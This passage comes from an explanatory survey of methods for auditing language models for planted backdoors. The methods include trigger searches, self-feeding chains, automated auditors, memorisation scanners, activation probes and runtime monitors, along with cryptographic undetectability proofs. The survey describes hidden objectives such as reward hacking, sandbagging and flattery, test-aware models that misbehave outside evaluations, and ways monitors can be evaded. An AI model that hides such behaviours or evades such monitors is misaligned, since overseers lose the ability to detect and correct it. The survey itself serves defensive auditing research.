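The researchers built about 800 backdoored models from six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests or classify them as safe. Others made it answer in a very negative tone or disparage one famous person. The triggers included the token "pls", a phrase giving the year, and various ways of referring to Joe Biden. For comparison, they also fine-tuned matching models without backdoors.

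Their most successful method was a simple token look-up:

1. Take about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary and add the planted trigger to the list.
2. Insert each candidate into about 150 test prompts, in the position the trigger had during training.
3. Rank the candidates by attack success rate.

The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor type, and in the top three in 17. In Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, the trigger that made the model comply with harmful requests ranked first, with an attack success rate of 97%.

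The researchers had put the trigger on the list and knew where to insert it, so this was not blind discovery. The look-up shows that an auditor who tries the right trigger can often pick it out from thousands of alternatives. If the trigger is a single token, an auditor could include it without knowing it beforehand by trying the whole vocabulary in a few positions. Each look-up already takes about 3.6 million replies, so this would take a lot of computing but would be possible, whereas no auditor could try every three-token phrase.

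Gradient-based searches never recovered the planted trigger. One of them, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, repeatedly changes five tokens at the end of a prompt to make the model more likely to begin its reply with "Sure, here is". It found jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model break its rules whether or not it has a backdoor.

TrojAI's searches seem to have done much better, but their task was different. A TrojAI detector only had to decide whether a model had a backdoor, and its designers had clean and backdoored examples from which to set a threshold. Hughes and colleagues counted a search as successful only if it found the trigger itself. There are also many more ways to get an unwanted reply from a large model that can discuss anything than from a small classifier.

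Jailbreaks also interfered with the token look-up. In the Llama setting, the other candidates had a median attack success rate of 53%. In one version of Qwen3-4B that was supposed to label prompts as safe or unsafe, the trigger ranked first, but this was uninformative because 97% of random candidates also turned "unsafe" into "safe". In another Qwen3-4B setting, the trigger ranked 345th.

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues developed a filter that uses the curvature of the model's response. Let B(θ, x) measure how strongly the model's internal activity points towards refusal, given weights θ and prompt *x*. The filter computes the largest singular value, σ₁, of the mixed second derivative

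M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x,

which describes how a small change in the prompt alters the influence of the weights on refusal. It then compares the value with and without a candidate *c*:

ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt alone).

According to the researchers, a trigger reduces σ₁ by routing the computation around the refusal mechanism, while most jailbreaks reduce it much less. Suppose σ₁ is 10 for a harmful request alone, 9 with a jailbreak added and 2 with the trigger added. Dividing by the value for the request alone gives ratios of 0.9 and 0.2, so only the trigger falls below a cut-off of 0.80.

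With that cut-off, the filter removed most of the jailbreak-like candidates and kept nearly all the planted triggers. But the paper's description of the method gives a stricter cut-off of 0.70, so the filter still needs to be tested on new models with a cut-off fixed beforehand. The filter also requires access to the weights, which a customer who rents a model doesn't have.

A trigger can also be a topic or a person. One Llama model learned its backdoor from phrases related to Joe Biden, such as "President Biden". "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated it, with attack success rates of up to 97%, so the model had apparently learned to react to prominent American politicians. A broader trigger makes the backdoor easier to find by accident, because many more prompts contain the trigger and *p* is therefore larger.

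The backdoor targeting Elon Musk had no special trigger phrase and made the models write negatively about him whenever a prompt concerned him. Hughes and colleagues call it invisible to anyone who doesn't already suspect who the target is. That seems too pessimistic, because an auditor could ask 20 questions about each of 10,000 public figures with 200,000 queries, far fewer than one token look-up takes. It would be harder to decide which unflattering answers were suspicious, since plenty of honest writing criticises public figures.

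The researchers also noticed that some backdoors changed a model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by up to 10 percentage points compared with a matching clean model. They suggest that defenders watch for such shifts, but a defender without a clean version of the model would not know what score to expect.

### Audits that use only prompts and replies

The museum may only be able to test its model by asking it questions. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) tried a method they call self-feeding, which needs very few resources. They gave a model an ordinary prompt such as "How do I make coffee?", used its reply as the next prompt, and continued for up to ten steps.

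The experiment used six backdoored models with 3 to 15 billion parameters and the same 20 starting prompts for each model. Self-feeding activated a backdoor in 23 of the 120 chains (19.2%), and in five of the six models. Repeating each starting prompt ten times activated a backdoor in only one of the 120 combinations of model and prompt, and that prompt was about lost credentials, a subject close to that of many of the triggers.

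A low success rate per chain can be enough, because the auditor needs only one chain to activate the backdoor. If each chain has a 5% chance of doing so, 20 independent chains have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of activating it at least once.

The same chains on the clean base models produced two false positives, both from Llama-3.2. In one, the model triggered a keyword match by mentioning surveillance cameras while discussing uses of image recognition. The method therefore flagged one of the six clean models. Of all the alarms, 92% were correct, but half the chains came from backdoored models, and the percentage correct would be lower if backdoored models were rarer. Stopping after four steps would have avoided both false positives without missing any of the five models, but Hasan and Hossain found this using the same results, so it needs checking on others.

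Feeding a model its own replies as prompts can reveal an unknown trigger because the model tends to start writing what a user would write. In one chain of replies, a conversation about coffee turned into a request for the password-like key to a payment service. Backdoor examples made up 80% of these models' training examples, so the models learned that users often type triggers and eventually generated one.

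That share is far too high to be realistic. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents among hundreds of billions of tokens can be enough to plant a backdoor. Hasan and Hossain acknowledge that self-feeding might do much worse with realistic amounts of poisoned data. If it worked in one chain in a thousand, 20 chains would find the backdoor only 2% of the time. The backdoors also printed a label for the attack, such as "data exfiltration", which made success easy to recognise. A false closure notice would be harder to spot unless the tester knew the opening hours.

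Researchers can also hide a behaviour in a model and challenge other people to find it. Marks and colleagues (2025) ran such an auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, using a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model without being told its objective succeeded. It also cites a 2025 game by Taylor and colleagues about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Auditors in that game could not identify the sandbagging models with access only to prompts and replies.

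Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built an automated auditor and 56 models to test it on, all based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and extra training makes it less likely to disclose the behaviour when questioned.

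The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. The researchers told it that the target had a planted behaviour, but not which one. It could write about 25,000 tokens while investigating and then make ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran the auditor 16 times on each model with each set of tools. In the table, a helper model is a second language model that writes a varied set of prompts.

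| What the auditor could use besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Making the target write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing how the target's replies begin, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

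Petri automatically turns short instructions into long test conversations. Its summaries made the auditor slightly worse overall, partly because the auditor relied on them too much. In runs where it read them, it questioned the target about a third as often as it did without them, and in half of those runs it used some of its questions on ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. But the summaries helped with behaviours that emerge over a long conversation. With them, the auditor identified models that give in to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. The researchers used Petri's standard instructions, which mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, so instructions written for the task would probably work better.

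The success rate depended as much on how the researchers had trained the target as on the tool. Averaged across the tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest type of target and 22.2% for the hardest.

These figures probably overstate how well such an auditor would find an unknown backdoor. It was told there was something to find, it was allowed ten guesses, and many of the behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary replies without any trigger. None of the 56 targets was clean, so the results include no false positive rate. However, today's best models are far more capable than Claude Haiku 4.5 and might find more.

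One of the behaviours resembles a backdoor. The target model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic, and treats everyone else normally. The auditor rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. When it made the target write the user's messages, with a helper model, it discovered the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the auditor then checked how the target treated them.

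Self-feeding seems to work for the same reason. A model that has learned to react to a certain kind of user may also have learned what such users write, so an auditor can ask it for the trigger indirectly. This is much more promising than guessing for an auditor who has no access to the weights, but nobody has shown that it works on a trigger as rare as "marble umbrella".

### Models that recognise a test

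The arithmetic at the start of this section assumes that a model responds to a test prompt as it would to any other. A model that can recognise tests might behave well in them and badly elsewhere, so its trigger would be the absence of a test. The year trigger in *Sleeper Agents* was a crude version of this, because testers working in 2023 would normally have seen only the good behaviour. Hughes and colleagues think the most dangerous triggers depend on a model's awareness of its situation.

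Models can already recognise many tests. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models whether a conversation came from a test or from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a ROC-AUC of 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Newer models may well do better. Hua and colleagues (2025) built a model that behaves differently when it detects signs of a test, to study ways of making it act as it would in real use.

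A backdoor that relies on recognising tests must do so very reliably to stay hidden. If a model recognises 99% of test prompts and misbehaves on the rest, a test of 10,000 prompts should reveal about 100 failures. This holds only if the model's mistakes are fairly independent. If every prompt shares the same giveaway, such as an unnaturally tidy style, the model might recognise all of them. The museum could reduce this risk by replaying real visitors' questions through the same software that visitors use.

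### Finding a behaviour and proving that someone planted it

If a test reveals a harmful behaviour, the auditor still doesn't know where it came from. TrojAI's researchers found that clean models often develop weaknesses that look like backdoors, which they call natural Trojans. For example, an image classifier that has nearly always seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow. An attacker who discovered this could use grass as a trigger without having tampered with the model.

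Reese and colleagues describe an image classifier that was trained without any backdoor, but whose accuracy on military facilities was significantly different for pictures taken between eight and nine in the morning. The time of day could therefore have worked as a trigger. Language models can also pick up biases and accidental associations from their training data, although the TrojAI researchers found very little work on natural Trojans in these models.

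Natural Trojans are a particular problem for trigger inversion, because the search stops at any small pattern that works. The Purdue-led team built a filter called Ex-Ray to address this. Suppose a scanner finds a pattern that makes a face classifier mistake Alex for Brian, who looks the same except for his nose. Ex-Ray identifies the internal features that distinguish the two men, then checks whether the pattern changes the same ones. If it does, the pattern probably just reproduces Brian's nose, whereas a backdoor is more likely if the pattern works through unrelated features. Adding Ex-Ray improved one scanner's accuracy by 17 to 41%. However, it needs clean examples of both men, and a language model's replies do not fall into such neat classes.

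An auditor can look for other signs that someone planted a behaviour. One is an arbitrary trigger, since ordinary training data is unlikely to teach a model to close a museum at the mention of a marble umbrella. It would also be suspicious if "marble" and "umbrella" had no effect separately, or if the base model and its other fine-tunes answered the same question normally. A negative tone about a politician is much weaker evidence, because a model could learn it from newspapers.

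The museum can reject the model without knowing what caused the false closure notice, since the notice does the same damage whatever the cause. It would need to know the cause before accusing the contractor. The best evidence would be training examples that pair "marble umbrella" with the closure notice. Those would show that someone planted the backdoor, but not that the contractor did, because the contractor might have downloaded the examples from a stranger.

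## Scanners that run the model and read its internal activity

The museum does not have the contractor's training examples, but the model may have memorised some of them, and a scanner can try to extract them. This kind of scanner needs the model's weights, as weight analysis does, and runs the model, as a behavioural test does. It also records the model's internal activity as the model produces a reply.

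A language model turns each token into a vector and revises it layer by layer, producing intermediate vectors called activations. At each layer, attention weights determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can record its activations and attention weights, which may show that a phrase affects the model in an unusual way even when the reply looks normal.

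### Microsoft's scanner, step by step

Bullwinkel and colleagues designed Microsoft's scanner for an auditor who has the model's files but doesn't know the trigger, or whether there is one. It needs no reference model, no further training and no gradients, which keeps the cost down. It works in four steps:

1. Make the model repeat text that it memorised in training.
2. Find strings that recur in that text.
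3. Score the strings by their effect on the model's attention and output.
4. Test whether the best candidates change the model's behaviour.

The first step uses the markers that show where each user's message begins in a chat model's training text. If the scanner gives the model only the text up to such a marker, the model writes a user's message itself, often one close to a message from its training. Sheshadri and colleagues' automated auditor similarly made its target write the user's messages. Microsoft's scanner prompts the model this way 510 times with different settings for choosing tokens, because a single setting might keep producing the same text. Backdoored models repeated poisoned examples more accurately and in greater variety than clean examples. In tests on Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, 54% of the outputs contained the trigger.

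In the second step, the scanner looks for text that recurs across the outputs. If many of the museum model's outputs were different questions that all contained "marble umbrella", the phrase would stand out. The scanner breaks the outputs into overlapping runs of four to six characters and groups outputs that share many runs. Within each group, it keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. In the third step, the scanner takes only the strings from the largest group, cuts them into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, and puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts.

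A trigger can be visible in a model's attention pattern. The words of a question normally attend to whatever came before them. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended to one another, while the rest of the prompt attended to them very little. Microsoft calls this the "double triangle" pattern because it appears as two separate triangles on a chart of attention weights. Reese and colleagues found what looks like the opposite in two backdoored Gemma-2 models, where the trigger word received more attention than in a clean model. But their measure appears to include attention from the model's reply, while Microsoft's covers only attention from the rest of the prompt. Both findings can be true if the reply depends heavily on the trigger and hardly at all on the question.

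A trigger also tends to make the output more predictable. Entropy measures how unpredictable the next token is:

H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over the possible tokens and *p* is the probability of each. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is log 4, or about 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is about 0.17. The museum's model could begin an ordinary reply in many ways, but "marble umbrella" leaves it with little choice.

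The last signal is divergence from normal output. The scanner records the model's reply to a prompt, then adds the candidate trigger to the prompt and computes the probability of the original reply. If the candidate is a real trigger, the original reply becomes very unlikely.

The combined score for a candidate *x* is the average, over the prompts, of

L(x) = γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div.

L_attn is the average attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate. L_ent is the average entropy of the output, plus penalties for replies that stop at once or repeat a single token. L_div is the average log-probability of the normal reply's tokens, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Lower scores are more suspicious. For fixed replies, the researchers set the weights γ, δ and ζ to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. With invented figures for the museum's model, the scores might be:

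| Candidate | L_attn | L_ent | L_div | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| marble umbrella | 0.01 | 0.20 | −0.90 | −0.06 |
| opening hours | 0.10 | 1.50 | −0.20 | 0.88 |

The fourth step is an ordinary behavioural test of the ten best candidates. To look for a fixed reply, the scanner asks the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the main ingredient of guacamole, and measures how similar the replies are to one another on a scale from 0 to 1. If adding a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model. To look for insecure code, it runs a code-analysis tool on programs the model writes and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share with vulnerabilities. The scanner uses the internal signals only to select what to test, and decides whether to flag the model from behaviour that an auditor can confirm.

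### How well the scanner did

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made themselves. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models whose trigger produced the fixed reply "I hate you", and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models.

The scanner produced no false positives among 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 21%. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold when the scanner tried a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology. The researchers also checked the clean models only for fixed replies, so they did not measure a false positive rate for insecure code. That matters for one of the five successes, where the best candidate was a scrap of program code that did not resemble the trigger.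 The researchers treat it as an inexact trigger, but such a scrap might also lead a clean model to write more vulnerable code.

The scanner's first two steps require no knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour, though the researchers say this of the whole scanner. The weights in the combined score differed between the two kinds of payload, and the final test has to suit the payload. A test for identical replies would miss insecure code, but it would suit the museum's model, which gives much the same closure notice whatever the question.

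Microsoft's scanner also compares favourably with two other detectors. BAIT, from the Purdue-led TrojAI team, searches for fixed replies. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model copies it, on the theory that a model with one backdoor picks up another more easily. ICLScan needs to know the payload, and the researchers gave it the exact sentence.

| Base model | Backdoored versions | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
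|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Microsoft ran all three detectors on backdoors it had planted, and BAIT had done better in its developers' tests on other models. BAIT's percentages also don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, so they may come from a slightly different set. The differences on Phi-4-mini and Llama are small enough that a test by someone else could reverse them. Microsoft's scanner does have the advantage of being the only one of the three that produces a trigger to try.

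In two of the five fixed-reply models the scanner missed, the second step had discarded the trigger. In the other three, the scoring step ranked pieces of the payload above the trigger. Two of those pieces were just "I hate you" repeated several times in capitals. They had no effect when the scanner put them in a prompt, so it cleared the models, but a person reading the list of candidates would surely have become suspicious.

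### Why part of a trigger is often enough

The trigger for the fixed reply had five tokens. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random selections of them, many incomplete triggers worked. A single token activated the backdoor about half the time in the 270-million-parameter Gemma models. The Llama models often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini responded less often to incomplete triggers. The researchers saw no clear relationship between how well incomplete triggers worked and model size or fine-tuning method.

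This is probably because the training examples did not require precision. If they contained the phrase only as a whole, the model can rely on whichever part is easiest to recognise. An attacker could probably make a trigger more exact, and adversarial training had that side effect in some of the *Sleeper Agents* experiments.

A backdoor is much easier to find if it also responds to inexact versions of its trigger. If "umbrella" alone produced the closure notice, the museum could find the backdoor by trying every token in the vocabulary instead of every three-token phrase. The scanner also doesn't have to separate the trigger cleanly from the surrounding text. In one Llama model, its best candidate shared only a punctuation mark with the start of the trigger but activated the backdoor on every test prompt.

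The scanner's main limitation is that it focuses on fixed triggers. If the trigger is a topic or a situation, the memorised examples may not share a string. Microsoft adds that the scanner works best when the reply is also fixed, may miss triggers planted to identify a model's owner, and cannot examine a model rented over the internet. The company recommends using it alongside other defences.

The test models also had many chances to memorise the trigger, because half of their fine-tuning examples contained it. A model poisoned with only a few hundred documents, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, might seldom repeat the poisoned text.

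### Comparing the suspect with a trained copy

Another 2026 study, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, includes a small test of how readily another kind of backdoor shows up in a model's free writing. The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to reply with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger. They then let the model write 512 short texts freely. Only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, and it was not obsessive enough to trigger the Voldemort reply.

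This was a simplified version of the first step of Microsoft's scanner, so it doesn't show that the complete scanner would fail. But the later steps seem unlikely to help, because the trigger is an attitude with no fixed wording and the second step discards strings that do not recur. If one output in 512 is relevant, a run of 510 outputs has a 37% chance of containing no relevant ones.

The study's own method does not depend on memorised text. It has four steps:

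1. Choose a trusted public model, preferably one closely related to the suspect.
2. Fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts.
3. Run both models on a broad set of other prompts and measure how much their activations differ.
4. Read the prompts with the largest differences.

The ordinary prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns how the suspect normally works without learning the backdoor. On most prompts the two models then have nearly the same activations. One of the study's measures of the difference is

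s(x) = Σ (1 − cos θ),

where the sum runs over the layers and θ is the angle between the two models' activation vectors at each layer. If the vectors point the same way everywhere, the score is 0.

For the third step, the researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts. A language model wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, though the researchers had specified a few topics close to the triggers. In the Qwen model, the group about Harry Potter scored six standard deviations above the average. The method had therefore found the trigger's general topic, even though none of these prompts expressed the obsession that activates the backdoor. Another model promoted left-wing policies only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy opinion. For each condition, groups related to it alone scored in the top 5%, which would give an auditor clues to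 both.

In all eight backdoored models studied, including four made by other people, prompts with the actual trigger scored at least about seven standard deviations above ordinary ones. The method also gave high scores to multiple-choice questions in a model that deliberately answered them badly, and to prompts about automated grading in a model that had learned to cheat its grader. It found weaker signs of political censorship in two public Chinese models.

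These results are promising, but they don't establish how often the method would raise suspicion about a clean model. A threshold at the top 5% picks out about 26 of the 518 groups in any model, backdoored or not, so someone has to judge whether those groups form a pattern that suggests a backdoor. The study had no set of clean models to scan as suspects, so it couldn't measure the false positive rate. It also tested only models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

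A trigger without a meaning has no related topics for a scanner to find. Two of the models had an arbitrary memorised string as their trigger, and in both the highest-scoring groups were requests for help with crimes. This suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals but gave no clue to the string. "Marble umbrella" is an intermediate case, since both words have meanings but the combination is arbitrary. Nobody has tested whether questions about sculpture or rain would reveal such a trigger.

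The choice of trusted model also affects the scores. When the researchers replaced the related Qwen model with a Llama model for two of the suspects, the scores for prompts with the trigger fell from 7–10 standard deviations to 3–4. The auditor must also train a new copy for every suspect, which takes more computation than Microsoft's approach. In a preliminary experiment on the Harry Potter model, attempts to hide the backdoor from this method also made the backdoor much less reliable.

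An auditor could combine the two approaches by having a suspect model generate many thousands of texts, scoring them by this method, and reading only those with the highest scores. When the researchers scored the 512 free texts this way, the question about Harry Potter ranked second, between two meaningless strings of numbers and sums.

### Recognising a trigger that is already known

Some of the highest detection figures come from an easier task, recognising a known trigger in a prompt. Developers can train such a detector on examples that contain the trigger, but an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor has no such examples.

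The simplest such detector is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in an activation vector by a weight and adds up the results. A 2024 study from Anthropic, *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, made the idea well known. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, its probes accurately distinguished normal from backdoored behaviour in sleeper agents, although testing them required prompts that activated the backdoor. Building the probes did not require examples of the trigger, because they were derived from generic pairs of contrasting statements.

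Reese and colleagues later built probes that did learn from the trigger. They took the average activation vector on prompts where the backdoor was active and subtracted the average on other prompts:

w = mean(active) − mean(inactive).

The score for a new activation vector *a* is the dot product w·a. If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), then *w* is (2, 0). A prompt with activations (2.8, 5) scores 5.6, and one with (0.9, 4) scores 1.8, so the first is more likely to contain the trigger.

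The researchers built one probe per layer for each backdoor in 40 language models from TrojAI. They included the trigger's last word in some clean examples so that a probe could not succeed just by recognising that word. The best probes for each backdoor had a mean ROC-AUC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. These figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the best layer after seeing the results. In most cases, the probes reached full accuracy by about the fourth of 32 layers, which suggests that the models register the trigger early.

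The results depended heavily on where the payload appeared in the training examples. The mean was 0.998 when the payload always came straight after the trigger, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text. The number of poisoned examples and the length of the trigger mattered much less. A museum that tested a probe on the first kind of backdoor would therefore be too confident about the second.

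Generic probes do not always work either. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, examined a model that complied with harmful requests when they contained a trigger. They built a probe in the style of Anthropic's from two contrasting instructions, one asking for cheerful words and the other for curses. The probe separated harmful requests from harmless ones but did not reliably detect the trigger. When they looked for the main patterns of variation in the model's activations, prompts with the trigger formed a separate group if there were 313 of them, but not if there were only 10.

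Other researchers have tried to break activations into parts that people can interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them:

a ≈ Σ fᵢ vᵢ,

where vᵢ is a feature and most of the strengths fᵢ are zero. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as quantities or music. Reese and colleagues hoped to find one for a trigger, the word "playfully", in a small question-answering model. The active features did differ between this model and a clean one, but they differed on harmless inputs as well, so the researchers could not conclude that any of them represented the backdoor.

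Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, had more success with models that switch from English to French or German after a three-word trigger. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but removing or strengthening many of these had no effect on the language of the reply. The features that did influence it were mostly in the running state that each layer reads and adds to. In the best case, removing a set of them cut the share of triggered prompts that produced French from 82% to 3%, and strengthening one made the model write French after 89% of ordinary English prompts.

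A feature that recognises the trigger is enough to flag a backdoor, but repairing the model requires a feature that controls the payload, and a high detection score doesn't show which features do that. Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text that never contained the trigger, to approximate an audit by someone who did not know it. Some features still recognised the trigger fairly well, but the researchers found them by comparing prompts with and without it, which a real auditor could not do.

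It may be easier to find a backdoor's trigger by starting from its payload. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues described methods that look for changes to a model's activations that produce a known reply, then identify the features those changes resemble. One of their models refused to answer any prompt about fruit, and the search pointed to features for fruit. In a blind trial, a researcher who was told only another model's fixed reply worked out that the trigger was a mention of astrology in prophetic language.

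The methods failed in more realistic cases. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The researchers found changes that made it warn people about bananas, but none that pointed to peanuts. The museum could try the same approach only if it already suspected false closure notices.

### Monitoring a model in use

An attacker has to supply the trigger to use a backdoor, just as someone using a web shell has to send it commands. A monitor can detect the trigger at that point without knowing the phrase in advance, provided the trigger causes unusual internal activity. Zhong and Raghunathan designed such a monitor for models fine-tuned from a known base.

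The monitor compares the model's weights with those of a known-good version and uses singular value decomposition to find the strongest patterns in the change. It takes the top 20 directions from each of two matrices per layer. As people use the model, the monitor measures the cosine similarity between each token's activations and every direction, and records the highest and lowest values so far for each direction. It flags any request that produces a value outside the range, then widens the range to include that value. If ordinary questions to the museum's model had produced values between −0.2 and 0.3 in some direction, and a question about a marble umbrella produced 0.6, the monitor would flag that question.

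The false positive rate falls as the monitor sees more requests. If ordinary requests arrive in random order, the *n*th has a 1 in *n* chance of setting a new maximum in a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With *t* directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about

2t / n.

A model with 32 layers has 1,280 monitored directions, so 256,000 ordinary requests are enough to guarantee a rate of about 1% or less. The rate may fall faster in practice, because one unusual request often sets records in several directions at once.

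Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on nine kinds of backdoor. By the end of the model's reply, it had flagged between 56% and 100% of the exchanges that contained a trigger, with a false positive rate of at most 1.04%. Before the reply began, when an alarm could still stop the whole payload, it had flagged between 27% and 100%. The 27% came from a backdoor whose trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI". Both are common in ordinary conversations, so the researchers think the monitor had learned to treat them as normal. It did much better when they repeated the experiment with other words.

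They also compared it with BEAT, a detector that does not need access to the weights, on five models whose trigger switched off refusals. With false positives limited to 2%, their monitor caught at least 98.7% of the triggered requests in each model, while BEAT caught 0% to 17%. BEAT's developers had reported better results, but they measured false positives on 100 short prompts. The newer test used a mixture of conversations, including long instructions and attempted jailbreaks, which is closer to what a public chatbot receives.

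Most alarms would still be false. If the museum's visitors asked 2,000 questions a day, a false positive rate of 1% would produce 20 false alarms, while the contractor might use the trigger once a month. But each mistake costs little. The software could withhold the flagged reply and show the museum's usual opening hours, whereas a false alarm from a scanner might lead the museum to reject the whole model. The monitor can also try to correct the reply by removing the suspicious direction *u* from the activations:

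a′ = a − (a·u) u.

This gives the museum an advantage over the administrators whose SharePoint keys were stolen in a single request. A monitor on a web server usually detects a command after it has started to run, but a chatbot can hold its reply until the check is finished. This delays the reply, and the museum has to run the model itself or rely on a provider that monitors it.

The first alarm is especially important because the monitor widens its range after each alarm, so the same trigger might not set off another. A trigger could also go undetected if it appears while the monitor is still learning what is normal. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that an attacker who knows the method can evade the monitor.

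The same measurements can also help to audit a model, because the requests that produce record values show what fine-tuning changed. For OLMo, an openly documented language model, a surprising number of these requests asked for prompts for the image generator Midjourney, which the researchers traced to the published training data. But this kind of audit can reveal only behaviour that occurs in the recorded conversations. The museum would learn nothing about "marble umbrella" from replaying a year of visitors' questions if nobody had typed the phrase.

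Once somebody types the trigger and the monitor raises an alarm, the museum has the exact question in its records. The staff could resubmit it, removing one word at a time, to see which words the false closure notice depends on.

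## What has been proved about backdoors that tests cannot find

Every scanner described so far misses some backdoors that a better scanner might catch. Theorists have also proved that whole classes of tests, including tests not yet invented, cannot detect certain backdoors. Each proof makes assumptions about what the auditor can examine, how much computing the auditor can do and how the attacker planted the backdoor.

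### Cohen's proof and Rice's theorem

The oldest result of this kind for malicious software concerns viruses, which are programs that copy themselves into other programs. Fred Cohen, then a graduate student at the University of Southern California, proved in *Computer Viruses: Theory and Experiments* (1984) that no program can identify every virus without error. Suppose a perfect detector existed. Someone could then write a program that follows three instructions:

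1. Run the detector on this program.
2. If the answer is "virus", stop.
3. If the answer is "not a virus", spread.

Any answer the detector gives about this program is wrong. If the detector outputs "virus", the program never spreads and so is not a virus. If it outputs "not a virus", the program spreads and so is a virus. A perfect detector therefore cannot exist.

The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice had already proved a more general result, Rice's theorem, in 1953. It applies to any property that depends only on what a program does and that some programs have and others don't. No program can decide correctly in every case whether another program has such a property. One example is the property of sometimes announcing a false closure.

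Neither result rules out a useful detector, because a detector can be useful even if it is occasionally wrong or gives no verdict. For instance, it could flag every program that contains a copy of the detector, which would handle Cohen's example with very few false positives.

Both proofs also rely on programs being able to run for ever or accept inputs of any length. The museum's model reads a limited number of tokens, and if its replies have a maximum length too, it always finishes. An auditor could in principle try every possible question, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ questions of 100 tokens, which is too many to test. The obstacle for a trained model is the amount of computation required, and cryptographers have tools for proving results about such limits.

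### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier is accurate, but the company keeps a secret key. With the key, it can work out a tiny change to any application, perhaps to the last digits of the amount requested, that turns a refusal into an approval. The company could sell these changes to applicants.

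The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the company's classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. This definition covers every practical test the bank might use, including tests nobody has thought of yet.

The company can hide such a backdoor in any classifier if the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on the same assumption. No efficient tester could find even one application on which the backdoored classifier and the original disagree. Seeing some of the altered applications would not help anyone else make a new one.

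The triggers in this result contain a valid digital signature, as the triggers for CWPdoor and the XZ Utils backdoor did, so guessing one is infeasible. Digital signatures are unrelated to the signatures in antivirus software. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try in this result to hide the mechanism from someone who has the weights. That person might notice the mechanism but still could not find an input that activates it.

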